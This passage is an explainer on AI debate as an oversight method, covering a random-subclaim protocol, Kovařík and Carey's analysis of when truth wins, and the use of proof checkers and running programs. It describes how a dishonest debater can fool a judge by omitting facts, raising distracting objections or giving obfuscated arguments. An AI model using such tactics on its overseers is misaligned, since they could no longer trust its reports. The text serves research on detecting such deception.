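*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. The proposer states which subclaims are true. The critic can win immediately by showing that the argument is too delicate. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.

If the proposer says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug when most do not, at least 17 of the 66 claims are false, and a critic who picks one of them at random will find a false one at least 26% of the time. If the proposer says 50, there may be only one false claim, and the chance could fall to 2%. Random picks therefore work better when the proposer has to claim a wide margin, and the critic doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

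If ρ is 4 and a debate has three rounds, it has at least a 1 in 64 (1/4³) chance of exposing a false argument. About 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. By comparison, the full tree would have about 970,000 end points if there were 99 subclaims at every level. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

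Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking for verdicts. When ρ is 50, three rounds require on the order of 125,000 queries. For delicate arguments, then, better debate rules won't be enough, and a better method would have to use some other knowledge of how the verdicts arise.

### When telling the truth wins

A debate can also run out of turns before the judge has seen enough to find the right answer. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) studied this in a model where the debaters play optimally and the judge updates its beliefs perfectly. The debaters can't lie about individual facts. Each may reveal N of them, and the judge then estimates the answer.

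If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the truth wins, because either side can reveal all of them alone. With just one more relevant fact, the result can be as wrong as possible. Kovařík and Carey describe three ways that this happens:

- **Unfair questions.** Suppose a machine is safe only if it passes four tests, each with a 50% chance, and each side may reveal three results. It passes all four. The honest side can show three passes, but the judge still thinks that the machine is only 50% likely to be safe. The other side just has to avoid mentioning the fourth test.
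- **Unstable debates.** If the question is whether the number of passes is odd, the judge learns nothing until it has seen every result. When passes are rare, it instead swings from near-certainty on one side to near-certainty on the other each time it hears of one.
- **Distracting evidence.** One side reveals an apparent problem that takes several turns to explain away, and keeps doing so until time runs out.

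The true side is more likely to win when the facts are independent pieces of evidence, such as separate reasons for and against buying a car. The judge can then add up their weights, and each side's best strategy is to use its strongest arguments. If each side presents its arguments from strongest to weakest, the judge can also tell when to stop. Suppose the judge is 95% sure of one side, which is about 3 in log-odds, where 0 means 50%. If the losing side's last argument was worth 0.4 and it has five turns left, it can add at most 2 and can no longer win.

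Kovařík and Carey also suggest that a debate is probably far from the truth if it matters a great deal who speaks last. Using this warning sign doesn't require knowing the answer.

### Ready-made models are not optimal players

A model that is only prompted to debate has not learned to win this game, and it doesn't search through possible arguments as the digit players did. The theorems therefore don't guarantee that its debates lead to the correct answer. The judge may accept a false answer because the critic overlooked an objection, or reject a true one because the proposer defended it badly.

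The experiments on weak judges also show little narrowing. In theory, most of debate's power comes from the later turns, but rebuttals hardly changed the verdicts in the code and logic debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, possibly because the problems were short enough for a judge to check after a single objection. If so, the results provide little evidence about arguments that no judge could read in full.

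A developer can write software that narrows the debate to a single disputed step, even if the models wouldn't do this on their own. The proposer numbers its steps, the critic must name the first faulty one, and the judge sees only that step and whatever it depends on. This makes it harder for either side to change the subject, but the critic still has to find the fault.

A critic's failure to name a flawed step is good evidence that an argument is sound only if the critic would probably have found a flaw if there were one. That is more plausible for a page of arithmetic than for a plan with 1,000 assumptions. For the plan, the system could ask the proposer for an argument that can tolerate some errors, such as one with several independent lines of evidence, or return the question as unresolved. Irving and colleagues likewise want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, if it can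 defend that admission against its opponent.

The last-speaker test also needs only a second run with the order reversed. If the verdict changes, the judge may just favour whichever side it reads last, but the user still has reason to distrust the result.

### What tools change

A judge can sometimes use a tool to answer the whole question without checking the long argument. For example, a judge that can run a standard primality test can quickly establish that RSA-2048 is not prime, and so reject the obfuscated argument without finding the false step.

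Once a dispute has narrowed to a program's behavior on one input, running the program can settle it, but only for that input. If the critic can't find an input that makes the program fail, a flaw can go undetected on inputs that nobody tried.

Proof checkers such as Lean suit the delicate arguments that the newer protocols reject. They check every step, so they can catch a single error that ruins a proof even when nobody knows where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using prover-estimator debate for the rest. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, and many claims about medicine, law or business have no useful formal version.

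Quotations from sources give the judge facts that neither debater can invent, as the pixels did in the digit game. Without such facts, a debate can be pointless, and Irving and colleagues give the example of debating whether a coin landed heads when nobody ever shows the coin. But even with debaters who could state only true facts, Kovařík and Carey's judge reached wrong answers when the debate was too short to include all the relevant ones.
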